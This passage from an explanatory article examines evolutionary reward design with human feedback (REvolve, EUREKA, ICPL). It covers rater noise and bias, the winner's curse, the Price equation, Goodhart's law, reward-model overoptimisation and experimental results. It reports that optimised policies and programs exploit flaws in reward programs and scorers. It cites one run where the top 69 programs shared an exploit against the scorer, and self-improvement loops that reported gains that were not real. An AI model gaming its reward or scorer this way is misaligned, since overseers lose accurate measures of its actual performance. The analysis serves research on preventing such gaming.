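Agreement among REvolve's evaluators is probably lower than in either study. The studies' annotators had detailed guidelines and answered questions about one feature at a time. Those in *Video Action Differencing* could also step through the frames, and took about three minutes per pair. "Which car drives better?" is closer to the question about human-like movement, where agreement was lowest.

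High agreement about clips also doesn't make the ratings of policies precise. If three people prefer the same clip, the second and third votes add little, because all three have seen the same 35 seconds of driving, and a policy may have driven unusually well or badly in that time by chance.

In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which human labels often disagreed with labels computed from a reward formula. Yuan and colleagues also warn of unreliable and confused annotators in large crowdsourced projects, and they filtered their own crowdsourced data twice. Ten volunteers who have had the task explained to them should be less of a problem.

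### A user study of ratings

The study by Kharyal and colleagues shows how much people vary when they can rate as they like. Eight participants rated short clips of simulated robots. Seven of them rated a robot arm reaching for a target, and six rated the hopping robot. They could use as many rating categories as they liked, add a new one below the lowest if they saw something worse, replay clips, and skip clips they were unsure about.

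Participants used between 4 and 12 categories, and some put only one clip in a category. They often gave different ratings to clips with similar total reward under the environment's own formula. Simulated raters, which most experiments use, can't do that because they compute their ratings from that total.

Kharyal and colleagues take this as a sign that people's preferences include things the formula leaves out. That may be right, since the instructions asked for slow, controlled movement from the arm. But inconsistent rating would produce the same pattern. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by showing people some clips twice, or by checking whether different people depart from the formula on the same clips. The second check may already be possible, because the team has released each participant's ratings.

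Evidence of this kind is scarce. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of preference-learning research from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on people other than themselves. The others relied on simulated evaluators. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023), for example, gives each of its 100 simulated annotators a level of rationality, a degree of short-sightedness and a probability of choosing the wrong clip by mistake.

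Randomly pressing the wrong button also shrinks the measured gap between policies. Suppose people truly prefer one policy 75% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 191 points. If they press the wrong button in 10% of comparisons, the observed share falls to 70% and the gap to 147 points. More votes won't restore the missing 44 points, but the better policy still scores higher. Kharyal and colleagues similarly conclude that their method recovers the right order from noisy ratings as long as better clips still get higher ratings on average.

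### Cycles, drift and fatigue

A single number per policy works only if preferences form a consistent order. *UniCBE* (2025) spells out the assumption: if A rates above B and B above C, then A should rate above C. Groups can violate it even when every member is perfectly consistent. Take three policies, one smooth, one fast and one cautious, and three evaluators who rank them like this:

- smooth, fast, cautious
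- fast, cautious, smooth
- cautious, smooth, fast

The smooth policy beats the fast one, the fast one beats the cautious one, and the cautious one beats the smooth one, each by two votes to one. If each pair is compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit gives all three policies the same rating and predicts even matches, which is wrong for every pair. A policy's rating also depends on which opponents it is compared with. If the smooth policy were compared only with the fast one, it would be rated 120 points higher than its opponent.

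Yu and colleagues list such cycles among the difficulties that simulated preferences hide. REvolve's data could hardly reveal a cycle, because its 200 comparisons are spread over 120 possible pairs. Most pairs get one or two votes, so a real cycle looks just like chance. One response is to ask about each quality separately. Yuan and colleagues' platform lets annotators compare two clips on several attributes. Their example is driving, where speed, safety and obeying the rules all matter.

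Having evaluators choose between clips protects against them becoming stricter, since a stricter evaluator still has to pick one of the two, but it doesn't protect against them changing what they look for. In the first generation, most votes may depend on which policy crashed. Once policies stop crashing, votes may depend on comfort. Elo puts both kinds of vote on one scale, so a policy that earned its rating by not crashing may keep it after evaluators start to care about something else. The risk grows with the length of the search. Yu and colleagues' volunteers spent two to three days on each experiment, with hours of waiting between rounds.

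Fatigue, the main obstacle in Takagi's survey, should be less of a problem in REvolve's short viewing sessions. Kharyal and colleagues' participants rated 115 or more clips in about an hour and reported an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. That average excludes the first three participants, because the researchers added the workload questionnaire partway through the study. A low reported workload doesn't prove that participants were as careful at the end of the session as at the start. Tired evaluators would presumably call more ties or choose more carelessly, and careless choices shrink the gaps between ratings just as wrong button presses do.

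### Errors that everyone makes

Averaging judgments from many people reduces noise, because one person's error is as likely to help a policy as to hurt it, but it doesn't remove bias that pushes most people's judgments in the same direction.

Yu and colleagues describe a volunteer who watched videos of six simulated humanoids and had to pick the one that ran fastest. The humanoids' true scores, hidden from the volunteer, were 0.6, 2.7, 4.5, 0.2, 2.5 and 5.9. The volunteer correctly ruled out the two that mostly spun on the spot and the two slower runners, but then picked the 4.5 over the 5.9. Those two were running in slightly different directions, and the volunteer judged speed by how soon a humanoid left the picture. Ten more people watching the same videos could easily have made the same mistake, and their agreement would have made the wrong choice look reliable. Yu and colleagues left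 another task out of their human trials because viewers couldn't tell from a video whether a robot dog was following its commands.

Votes on text have the same problem. *SciArena* (2025), a platform that ranks language models by votes on their answers about scientific literature, lists answer length and formatting as factors that can distort the votes.

Comparing groups of evaluators is a weak test for shared bias, because it can't detect a mistake that the groups make equally often. *AlignDiff* compared how accurately men and women, and people with and without AI experience, answered a questionnaire about robot behaviour. It found no significant differences and concluded that the questionnaire was unbiased. Checking the votes against a measured quantity, such as the robot's actual speed, can expose a shared mistake, but only for measurable qualities.

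Suppose two policies are equally good, but one has a habit that looks better on video, so people choose it 60% of the time. That preference gives it a lead of 70 Elo points, which equals the standard error after one generation of 200 comparisons. With 20,000 comparisons, the standard error would fall to 7 points, but the policy with the flattering habit would still be 70 points ahead.

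## What does selection do with errors in the scores?

An error in a rating starts to matter when the search uses the rating to choose parents. Choosing the highest-rated candidates favors those that are good, but also those that were rated too high by chance or have traits that evaluators overrate.

### How strongly each rule selects

Breeders measure selection pressure by the selection differential, which is the average score of the chosen parents minus the average score of all candidates. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the scores gives the selection intensity, which can be compared across populations. For normally distributed scores, Walsh and Lynch's textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean* gives an intensity of 1.27 for breeding from the top 25% and 2.06 for breeding from the top 5%.

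The usual rules differ widely when they choose among 16 candidates:

| Rule | How it picks a parent | Selection intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Best only, as in EUREKA | the highest score of the 16 | 1.77 |
| Best four | any of the top four, with equal chances | 1.20 |
| Above average | any candidate above the average, with equal chances | about 0.80 |
| Tournament of two | the better of two candidates drawn at random | 0.56 |
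| Fitness-proportional, with raw Elo ratings | a random draw, with chances proportional to ratings | 0.07 |

The last row assumes ratings with a mean of 1,500 and a standard deviation of 100. If a program's chance of being selected is proportional to its rating, the selection differential is the variance divided by the mean, 10,000/1,500, or only about 7 points. Weights of 10^(rating/400), which match the odds in the Elo formula, would give an intensity of roughly 0.58.

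REvolve combines above-average admission with a weighted draw of parents, so its overall pressure depends heavily on the weights.

### The winner is usually worse than its score

Suppose true fitness varies between candidates with a standard deviation of 1, and evaluator noise adds an independent error that also has a standard deviation of 1. If both follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 candidates looks like this:

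```
variance of measured fitness       1 + 1 = 2
standard deviation                 √2 ≈ 1.41
expected top score of 16           1.77 × 1.41 ≈ 2.50
share of the variance that is real 1 / 2
expected true fitness of winner    0.5 × 2.50 ≈ 1.25
```

Half of the winner's score is luck, so if evaluators rejudged the same candidate from scratch, its new score would average 1.25. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Each score is unbiased on its own, but looking only at the highest one introduces bias.

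Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in a similar search. A language model rewrote its own instructions for a classification or maths task, four versions at a time, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test items. They also scored each version on 600 separate items. With 16 test items, the winner's real lead over its generation's average was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead, depending on the model and task. The calculation above, with the right variances, predicted that share with an average error of 0.06. It overestimated the share where a few rewrites were catastrophically bad, because scores there are not normally distributed.

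Choosing the candidate with the highest score is still sensible, even though the winner's curse inflates that score. If all 16 scores are equally noisy, discounting each by half leaves their order unchanged. The order can change when some candidates have had fewer comparisons, because their scores should be discounted more. A newcomer rated 1,600 after 12 comparisons is probably worse than an older policy with the same rating after 100, since more of the newcomer's score is likely to be luck.

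### What the children inherit

Animal breeders had to work out how much of a parent's advantage reaches the next generation. Jay Lush, who taught animal breeding at Iowa State University, gave the answer in the 1945 edition of his textbook. Lohmann Information's *Jay Lush*, a memoir by a former student, quotes Lush's statement that the improvement will be "only a fraction of the selection differential". The modern form is the breeder's equation:

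```
R = h² × S
```

S is the selection differential, R is the resulting change in the next generation's average, and h² is heritability, the share of the variation that parents pass on. Litter size in pigs has a heritability of about 0.10, so a selection differential of three piglets raises the next generation's average litter size by about 0.3 piglets.

For the 16 candidates, S is 2.50. If the children inherited all of the winner's true fitness, h² would be 0.5 and R would be 1.25. But a child inherits the reward program, not the trained policy, so it doesn't inherit the benefit of a lucky training run. If training luck accounts for 0.4 of the variance in true fitness, heritability falls to 0.6/2 = 0.3 and R falls to 0.75. The parent's policy is still as good as it was, which matters at the end of a search because REvolve returns a policy.

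Walsh and Lynch list conditions for the breeder's equation, and a language model that writes the offspring can break all of them.

- The average must stay the same when there is no selection. A language model's edits are not neutral, so the average can rise or fall even if parents are chosen at random.
- A child's expected quality must rise in a straight line with its parent's score. A model can easily fix an obvious mistake in a bad program, while a good program has few mistakes left to fix and many ways to get worse.
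- If a parent gets more children than its score alone would earn, the reason must not also affect how good those children are. In REvolve, a program on a highly rated island gets extra children, and the island also supplies the other parent for a crossover.

The Price equation needs none of these conditions. Price (1970) published it as a short note on genetics and pointed out that it also applies to selection outside genetics. Price's example was a course that some students fail. The covariance between IQ and passing gives the difference in average IQ between the students who enter and the students who finish, and a second term covers any change in their IQs during the course. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, writes it in modern notation:

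```
w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)
```

Here z is a parent's true fitness, w is its number of children, Δz is the difference in true fitness between its children and itself, and a bar marks an average. The covariance measures the effect of selection, and the last term measures the effect of transmission.

If four programs with true fitness 0, 1, 2 and 3 have 0, 0, 1 and 3 children, selection raises mean fitness by 1.25. If each rewrite loses 0.5 on average, transmission contributes −0.5 and the next generation is 0.75 better than the last. If each rewrite loses 1.5, the next generation is 0.25 worse, even though the best program had the most children. Each parent's Δz, the change in fitness from rewriting, is multiplied by w, its number of children, so losses in rewriting the most successful parents matter most. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*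 (Frank, 2011) describes the general pattern as a balance between improvement by selection and decay in transmission.

When language models rewrite something, the new version is often worse than the old one. Hu and Tang found that the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the version they started from, and on average they lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 percentage points. Using stronger models made little difference. Rewrites of reward programs may turn out differently, since evaluators' comments point GPT-4 to specific faults. Anyone running REvolve could check by comparing each child's score with its parent's.

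### Why a rising average proves little

Hazra and colleagues intended each island's average score to rise steadily, but it would rise even if every policy drove equally well. Suppose all differences between ratings are noise with a standard deviation of 70 points, and an island has two members with an average of 1,500. The island admits only newcomers that score above 1,500, and these average about 1,556. After one admission, the island's average is about 1,519, although nothing has improved. Later comparisons can correct these inflated ratings, but only if the old policies play enough new matches.

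A chart of the best score so far has the same problem. The highest of 16 random errors averages 1.77 standard deviations. Seven generations produce 112 programs, and the highest of 112 errors averages about 2.55. If the noise has a standard deviation of 70 points, the best score would rise by about 54 points over the search even if the programs didn't improve.

True fitness can even fall while every recorded step is a gain. If 16 rewrites are all 0.5 worse than their parent, the noise in their scores has a standard deviation of 1, and the parent's score is exact, at least one rewrite will outscore the parent 99.7% of the time. A search that accepts that rewrite records an improvement, although true fitness has fallen by 0.5. Hu and Tang prove a general version of this for searches that draw fresh test items in each generation.

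Most searches reuse their test items, so a parent that got in through a lucky score keeps that score, and later candidates have to beat an inflated score. This can block harmful changes, but it can also keep out real improvements. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in, and their data were consistent with it but did not establish the cause. An island full of overrated members could raise REvolve's threshold for admission in the same way.

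In their pre-registered experiments, the final score exceeded accuracy on separate items by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 test items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. On one task, loops with 16 items reported a gain of 12.5 points but ended 0.6 points below their starting accuracy.

Judging the final policy again removes the part of its score that came from luck in selection. Hazra and colleagues recruited new evaluators for their final comparison and used a hand-written formula for their progress charts, and both choices help. But new evaluators do not remove a bias they share with the old ones.

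### Better measurement also selects for flattering habits

Now suppose that part of the error is shared evaluator bias, such as a liking for cars that look smooth on video. Give true fitness a variance of 1, bias a variance of 0.5 and noise a variance of 0.5, all independent. The total is still 2, so the winner's expected score is still 2.50, and each component contributes in proportion to its variance. More evaluators can remove the noise:

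| Expected value for the best of 16 | With noise | Without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Measured fitness | 2.50 | 2.16 |
| True fitness | 1.25 | 1.44 |
| Shared bias | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Luck | 0.62 | 0 |

Removing all the noise raises the winner's true fitness by about 15%, but it also raises its flattering qualities by about 15%, because the search selects more accurately for everything evaluators like, including what they are wrong to like. The extra evaluators are still worth having in this example because true fitness goes up. If new evaluators judged the winner of the noisy search, they would score it at 1.87 on average, which removes the luck from its original score but still overstates its true fitness by half.

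Machine-learning researchers have found the same limit with ensembles, in which several reward models score the same output. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier work showing that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes, and so can people watching the same clip.

Selection can also lower true fitness, if the bias favours bad candidates strongly enough. Write T for true fitness, B for bias and M for the measured score. Choosing a high M raises the expected T only if the two have a positive covariance:

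```
M = T + B + noise
Cov(T, M) = Var(T) + Cov(T, B)
```

True fitness therefore falls when its covariance with the bias is negative and larger in magnitude than its own variance. The bias must then drop by more than one unit, on average, for each extra unit of true fitness. This can happen only if the bias varies more between candidates than true fitness does. In the table's example the bias varies less, so selection could not lower true fitness, whatever the correlation between the two.

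The condition becomes easier to meet late in a search. Once every policy drives competently, true fitness might have a standard deviation of 0.5 while the bias has one of 1. Suppose the best drivers brake early at junctions and look hesitant on video, so that true fitness and bias have a correlation of −0.8. With the same noise as before, choosing the best of 16 lowers true fitness by 0.27 and raises the bias by 1.09. Without noise, true fitness would fall by 0.39, so adding evaluators to reduce the noise makes the result worse in this case.

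### Goodhart's law and rare, large errors

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it, following Manheim and Garrabrant. The regressional and extremal mechanisms require only a search and an imperfect score.

The winner's curse is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. The score and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so the highest scorer is usually not as good as it looks. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest is unlikely to be the best. Selecting on the score usually still brings some improvement, and a statistician can estimate how much.

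In the extremal form, the search reaches candidates for which the usual correlation between score and quality no longer holds. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two are ordinary outputs that each occur 49% of the time, with true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third occurs 2% of the time and has an acceptability of 0.4, but gets the highest score because of a spurious feature. The better of the two ordinary outputs scores higher than the other, so the score looks sound to anyone who checks typical cases.

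The more candidates a search tries, the more likely it is to encounter a rare failure that scores well. If each reward program had an independent 2% chance of producing one, a batch of 16 would have a 28% chance of containing at least one, and seven generations of 16 would have a 90% chance. Once such a failure has the top score, its program is likely to become a parent, and its children may inherit the flaw.

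The size of rare errors matters as much as their frequency. Errors have heavy tails if extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. If true fitness and error are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, a measured score of 10 is on average half fitness and half error. Suppose instead that one candidate in a thousand gets an error of about 10. A true fitness above 5 occurs about once in 3.5 million candidates, so a score of 10 almost certainly comes from one of these large errors. When errors have heavy tails, higher scores eventually become worse evidence of true fitness.

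*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that when a measure equals the goal plus an error, the effect of selection depends on how the errors are distributed. Normally distributed errors weaken the link between measure and goal only slightly. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation turns negative among the top scores. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show a related result for reinforcement learning from human feedback: harder optimisation can keep raising real quality when errors have light tails, but with heavy tails some policies reach arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the model before training. The reward models they tested appeared to have light tails.

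Pairwise votes limit the damage somewhat. A policy can at most win all its comparisons, so a trick that impresses evaluators can raise its rating only so far in one generation. This caps the number of children the policy gets under a weighted draw, but it doesn't help if the selection rule takes only the best, since any lead is enough.

Newer selection rules are designed to adapt to the upper tail of the scores. *Whether or Where?* (2026) describes one called Best-of-Tails, which estimates the tail's shape and uses it to set how cautiously to select. That shape would be hard to estimate in REvolve, where the 16 scores in each generation include only one or two extreme values.

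### How does the pressure compare with training on a reward model?

The best-known evidence on selecting too hard comes from language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and then optimised against the smaller models. They found what researchers call overoptimisation: the large model's score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

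The usual measure of optimisation in this work is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives how far a probability distribution has moved from where it started. Its unit is the nat, equal to about 1.44 bits. Choosing the best of n candidates has a known divergence:

```
log n − (n − 1)/n = 2.77 − 0.94 ≈ 1.84 nats for n = 16
```

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, extended the earlier work by asking how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They prove an upper limit on the real gain over an average answer:

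```
gain ≤ σ × √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )
```

K is the divergence in nats, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of true quality, and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. For K = 1.84, the limit on the gain is 1.92 standard deviations. Choosing the best of 16 with perfect scores gains 1.77 standard deviations, close to that limit.

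The limit grows very slowly with data. If p is 1, it is 3.5 standard deviations for 200 comparisons and 4.6 for 20,000. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, Aouad and colleagues found that the best achievable gain closely followed the square root of log M, even when noise had flipped a third of the labels. They conclude that optimising a reward resembles using noisy comparisons to choose among normally distributed candidates. This gives some support to the simple model of 16 candidates, although the preferences in these experiments came from a 70-billion-parameter reward model rather than people.

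One generation of selection is mild compared with the strongest selection in those experiments, which took the best of 8,192 answers, or 8.0 nats. But the pressure adds up over generations. Five rounds of keeping only the best candidate, as in EUREKA, add up to at most 9.2 nats compared with a chain of rewrites whose parents are picked at random. Matching that in one round would require taking the best of about 26,000 candidates. Weighted draws like REvolve's add less per generation.

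These figures cover only the outer loop. The inner loop trains each policy with no limit on divergence, so the policy may exploit flaws in the reward program as fully as the learner's ability allows. The outer loop catches such a flaw only if it is visible in the clips.

REvolve avoids one source of error by not using a learned reward model. A reward model has to extrapolate to behaviour unlike anything in its training data, while evaluators watch the new behaviour itself. Overoptimisation can still occur, however. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and found that win rates judged by GPT-4 followed the same rise and fall. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and might have made it worse.

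### People supply very few bits

Choosing one candidate from 16 gives at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information. In ICPL, the evaluator picks the best and the worst of six videos, which allows 6 × 5 = 30 possible answers, so each answer gives at most 4.9 bits. Five rounds and the final choice among the five winners give at most 26.9 bits in total. REvolve collects more judgements, but even a perfect ranking of 16 policies contains only 44 bits, and noise reduces all of these figures.

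The human feedback in an ICPL run carries too little information to specify a reward program from scratch. Setting the weights of six reward terms to two significant digits would take 39 bits, more than ICPL collects in a whole run, and would still not specify the terms themselves. Comments provide at most one more bit for each independent checkbox. Most of the program has to come from the language model's prior knowledge of code, physics and the task.

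A comparison by Yu and colleagues clearly shows that GPT-4 started with a great deal of useful knowledge. The task was to make a simulated four-legged robot run. GPT-4 wrote 30 programs with no feedback, and its best score over five attempts was 9.35. ICPL reached 12.04 with a simulated evaluator that always chose correctly. PEBBLE, a method that learns a reward from comparisons without a language model, reached 8.54 after 15,000 comparisons. Scores varied a lot between attempts, so the exact gaps mean little.

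Relying on this knowledge limits the search, because evaluators can choose only among the behaviours that the model's programs produce. Yu and colleagues report that ICPL's results depended on how varied the first programs were, and that they had no way to ensure variety except to rely on the model.

### Strong pressure uses up variety

Selection works only on differences between candidates, and strong selection removes those differences. When a single program is the parent of the whole next generation, as in EUREKA, candidates differ only by their latest rewrites, so the search can easily converge prematurely.

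Lush saw that selection narrows the variation in a herd and expected this to affect progress very slowly. Large experiments on fruit flies support this. After 50 generations, the total response was about 40 times the response in the first generation. Those populations were much larger than 16, and they didn't descend from a single parent in each generation.

A loss of variety reduces true gains more than it reduces errors. In the example with shared bias, suppose the standard deviation of true fitness falls from 1 to 0.5 while the bias and the noise stay as they were:

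| Gain from choosing the best of 16 | Early, with varied programs | Late, with similar programs |
|---|---|---|
| True fitness | 1.25 | 0.39 |
| Shared bias | 0.62 | 0.79 |

Early in the search, selection raises true fitness twice as much as it raises bias. Later the ratio reverses, and the scores would not show the change. This is a reason to stop a search once the policies look about equally good, rather than when the ratings stop rising.

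Variety in the code is not enough either. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) examined 600 runs in which language models evolved programs for automatic scorers. In the worst run on a scheduling task, the top 69 programs had different code but all used the same exploit against the scorer. More than a third of all candidates in that run had the exploit's score. Separate islands slow the spread of such an exploit, but it can still migrate between them.

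Weaker selection reduces the risk from both problems. In the example without shared bias, breeding from the best four candidates instead of the best one lowers the expected gain in true fitness per generation by about a third, from 1.25 to 0.85. But the search keeps four designs, and one lucky score determines at most part of the next generation. Weaker selection helps more when scores are noisy, because the top scorer is then less likely to be the best candidate, and when enough generations remain to combine the designs the search has kept. In the last generation, variety has no further use, so the search may as well take the candidate with the best score.

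## How well has it worked in experiments?

REvolve beat every other automatic method it was tested against on all three simulated tasks. New evaluators preferred its policies to those of a human-guided version of EUREKA in an estimated 54% to 61% of comparisons, and they rated its driving almost as highly as a person's. The leads are modest, though, and each search ran only twice. It is also unclear how much evolution contributes, since GPT-4 can write some good reward programs without feedback.

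### Four searches and an expert

Hazra and colleagues used the driving task, a humanoid that has to run for 1,000 steps without falling, and a robot hand that has 400 steps to turn a handle and open a door. They compared four versions of the search:

| | Human votes and comments | Hand-written fitness formula |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a population | REvolve | REvolve Auto |
| Rewrites a single winner | EUREKA | EUREKA Auto |

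Each version trained 16 policies in each of seven generations, or 112 per run. The fifth competitor was an expert-written reward. For driving, Hazra and colleagues took its form from earlier work and tuned the weights of its four terms. For the other two tasks, they used the rewards that come with the simulated environments.

The researchers first scored the finished policies with the fitness formulas. The driving formula gives marks for keeping to a target speed and staying close to the planned path, and it penalises collisions. The humanoid's score is its average forward speed, or zero if it falls. The hand scores more for opening the door sooner. REvolve with human feedback came first on all three tasks, and only a human driver outscored it at driving. Every version of the search beat the expert reward. Scores levelled off by the fifth generation.

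In driving, the best REvolve program scored 0.84 and the best REvolve Auto program scored 0.81. The expert reward scored 0.65 with its best weights and 0.26 with its worst. Hazra and colleagues list 17 sets of weights for the expert reward, compared with 112 programs in a REvolve run, so some of REvolve's lead may come from having more attempts.

REvolve beat REvolve Auto on this measure, which is surprising because REvolve Auto chose its parents by the same formula that produced the scores. REvolve may have done better because its prompts to GPT-4 contained human evaluators' comments as well as training statistics for each reward term, while REvolve Auto's prompts contained only the statistics. But a gap of 0.03 over two runs could also be due to chance.

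Two runs per method can't establish much on a single task. Even if both REvolve runs beat both EUREKA runs, that would happen by chance one time in six if the two methods were equally good. The same result on all three tasks would happen by chance about once in 216 times. REvolve's consistency across tasks is therefore better evidence than its lead on any one of them.

### What new evaluators preferred

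For the second measure, evaluators who had taken no part in the search compared clips of the best policy from each method, and Hazra and colleagues turned their choices into Elo ratings. The table shows the share of comparisons that REvolve should win based on those ratings, counting a tie as half a win.

| REvolve against | Driving | Humanoid running | Opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 48% | – | – |
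| REvolve Auto | 57% | 60% | 60% |
| EUREKA with human feedback | 61% | 54% | 60% |
| EUREKA Auto | 72% | 71% | 70% |
| Expert reward | 74% | 74% | 74% |

In driving, REvolve was rated 1,575, compared with 1,586 for the human driver and 1,499 for EUREKA with human feedback. On the humanoid task, REvolve was rated 1,586 and EUREKA 1,557, a gap equivalent to REvolve winning about 11 times in 20.

Some of these gaps are small compared with the noise in the ratings. With the update rule that REvolve uses, a lead of about 75 points has an 84% chance of being real. REvolve led EUREKA with human feedback by 76 points in driving, 72 in door opening and 29 in humanoid running. The first two leads are reasonable evidence, but the third could easily be luck. The 11-point gap between REvolve and the human driver is too small to show which people preferred. But every policy started at 1,500 and ratings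 move slowly, so the true differences may be larger than those in the table.

The near tie with a human also applies only to short clips from the city where the policy learned to drive. When Hazra and colleagues tested new policies in heavier traffic, the human kept driving far longer than the policies did.

### Human feedback and populations helped about equally

The four searches differ in two ways, so comparing their ratings gives a rough estimate of each difference's effect, shown below as gains in Elo points.

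| Change | Driving | Humanoid running | Opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback replaces the formula, in REvolve | 46 | 72 | 70 |
| Human feedback replaces the formula, in EUREKA | 88 | 123 | 79 |
| A population replaces the single winner, with human feedback | 76 | 29 | 72 |
| A population replaces the single winner, with the formula | 118 | 80 | 81 |

Human feedback raised ratings by 80 points on average, and using a population raised them by 76. Either gain alone would mean winning about 61% of comparisons. All 12 differences are in the same direction, but they aren't independent, because each column comes from only four ratings.

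The gain from human feedback is smaller than the motivation for REvolve suggests. Hazra and colleagues chose tasks where good behaviour is supposedly hard to put into words, but they put much of it into GPT-4's prompt. The driving prompt specifies smooth driving at 9.0 to 10.5 metres per second, close to the centre of the road, and defines success as 1,000 steps without a crash. The fitness formula and the expert reward use the same target speed. Evaluators therefore didn't have to convey most of what good driving means, and the formula could replace them fairly well. In the votes, REvolve Auto finished ahead of EUREKA with human feedback in driving and, by two points, in door opening.

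The winning driving program is also less carefully designed than one might expect from its score. It subtracts 100 for a collision and 10 for driving slower than 4.5 metres per second, but then limits each step's total reward to between −1 and 1. A step with a crash and a step of slow driving therefore both score exactly −1. A crash is penalized more overall only because it ends the run and prevents any later rewards.

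### EUREKA on 29 tasks

EUREKA was tested much more widely than REvolve was, but mostly without people. Ma and colleagues used 29 simulated tasks and ten kinds of robot, and each task had an automatic fitness formula. They report that EUREKA's rewards outperformed expert rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52% on a scale that compares both with training directly on the fitness formula. In their breakdown, EUREKA matched or beat the experts on all nine tasks in one benchmark and on 15 of 20 two-handed tasks in another. Those 24 tasks are 83% of the 29, so the reported figure appears to include ties.

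The result is still strong, because Ma and colleagues trained five new policies on each final reward and averaged their scores, which removes most of the luck of a single training run. They also kept training settings that other researchers had tuned for the expert rewards, which should have favoured the experts. EUREKA's advantage was that it could try up to 400 programs per task and pick the best using the same measure as the final comparison.

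Ma and colleagues tested a person's written critiques on one task, humanoid running. Twenty people unfamiliar with the experiment compared a video of the resulting policy with one from EUREKA's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the human-guided policy, which ran a little slower but with a steadier gait.

This is good evidence that a formula for speed can miss something most people care about. It is much weaker evidence about the method, because all 20 people judged the same two policies. More searches would be needed to show whether written comments usually produce a better runner, since adding viewers would only make it more certain that people prefer this particular one.

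### Forty-nine choices in ICPL

Yu and colleagues first tested ICPL with a simulated evaluator, a program that always picks the policies with the highest and lowest true scores. They compared ICPL with three methods that learn a reward model from pairwise comparisons: PrefPPO, PEBBLE and SURF. ICPL used 49 comparisons per run, while the other methods were allowed 49, 150, 1,500 or 15,000. They also had GPT-4 write as many programs as ICPL did, but without feedback.

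Every method got the maximum score on the two simplest of the nine tasks. On the other seven, ICPL beat all three reward-model methods, even when those methods had 15,000 comparisons. Yu and colleagues then repeated five of the tasks with real people. Higher scores are better, but the units differ between tasks.

| Task | Best reward-model method, 15,000 comparisons | GPT-4, no feedback | ICPL, simulated evaluator | ICPL, real person |
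|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter hovering | −0.231 | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
| Four-legged robot running | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid running | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| Shadow Hand turning an object | 0.32 | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| Allegro Hand turning an object | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

ICPL did worse with feedback from real people than with the simulated evaluator on four of the five tasks. With real people, it scored higher than GPT-4 without feedback on all five, but by only about 1% for the humanoid and the Allegro Hand. Yu and colleagues count it as better than GPT-4 on only three tasks.

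Each figure is the highest score from five attempts, which makes unreliable methods look better than they are. For the four-legged robot, scores had a standard deviation of 2.35 without feedback and 0.37 with a human evaluator. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five is about 1.16 standard deviations above the average, so a typical attempt would score about 6.6 without feedback and 10.7 with a human evaluator. Human choices may therefore improve the reliability of a search more than its best result.

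The other four tasks were unsuitable for the human trials because GPT-4 had already solved three of them without feedback, and viewers couldn't judge from video whether the robot dog in the fourth was obeying commands. The human results therefore apply only to tasks where viewers can judge the policy from a short clip.

The most convincing evidence for using human judgement comes from a tenth task, making a humanoid jump like a person. GPT-4's programs often made the humanoid lift one leg and then push off with the other, which would have satisfied a formula based on height above the ground. In the first round, the volunteer guiding the search passed over this movement and chose a humanoid that tried to jump with both legs but never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the humanoid was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before it jumped.

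Twenty other volunteers compared the final jump with the best one GPT-4 had produced without feedback, which another volunteer had picked from five separate batches of programs. Seventeen preferred the human-guided jump. If viewers had no preference, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in 400. As with EUREKA's runner, the vote shows a preference between two particular policies. But the first-round choice shows how a person can help in a way that a simple score cannot, by choosing a failed attempt that is heading in the right direction.

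### How much human judgement does the method save?

Yu and colleagues say that ICPL cuts the human effort in preference learning by a factor of at least 30. Their results support this for the methods and settings they tested, but most of the reduction seems to come from GPT-4's existing knowledge. Even without feedback, GPT-4 outscored every reward-model method given 15,000 comparisons on all seven harder tasks. Someone would still have to pick the best of its 30 policies, which takes 29 comparisons.

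The reward models had to learn each task from comparisons alone, while GPT-4 received a description of the task and the code that defined its variables. Comparing ICPL with GPT-4 alone is therefore a better way to see what the human choices add. With real people choosing, the gains over GPT-4 alone range from large to almost nothing.

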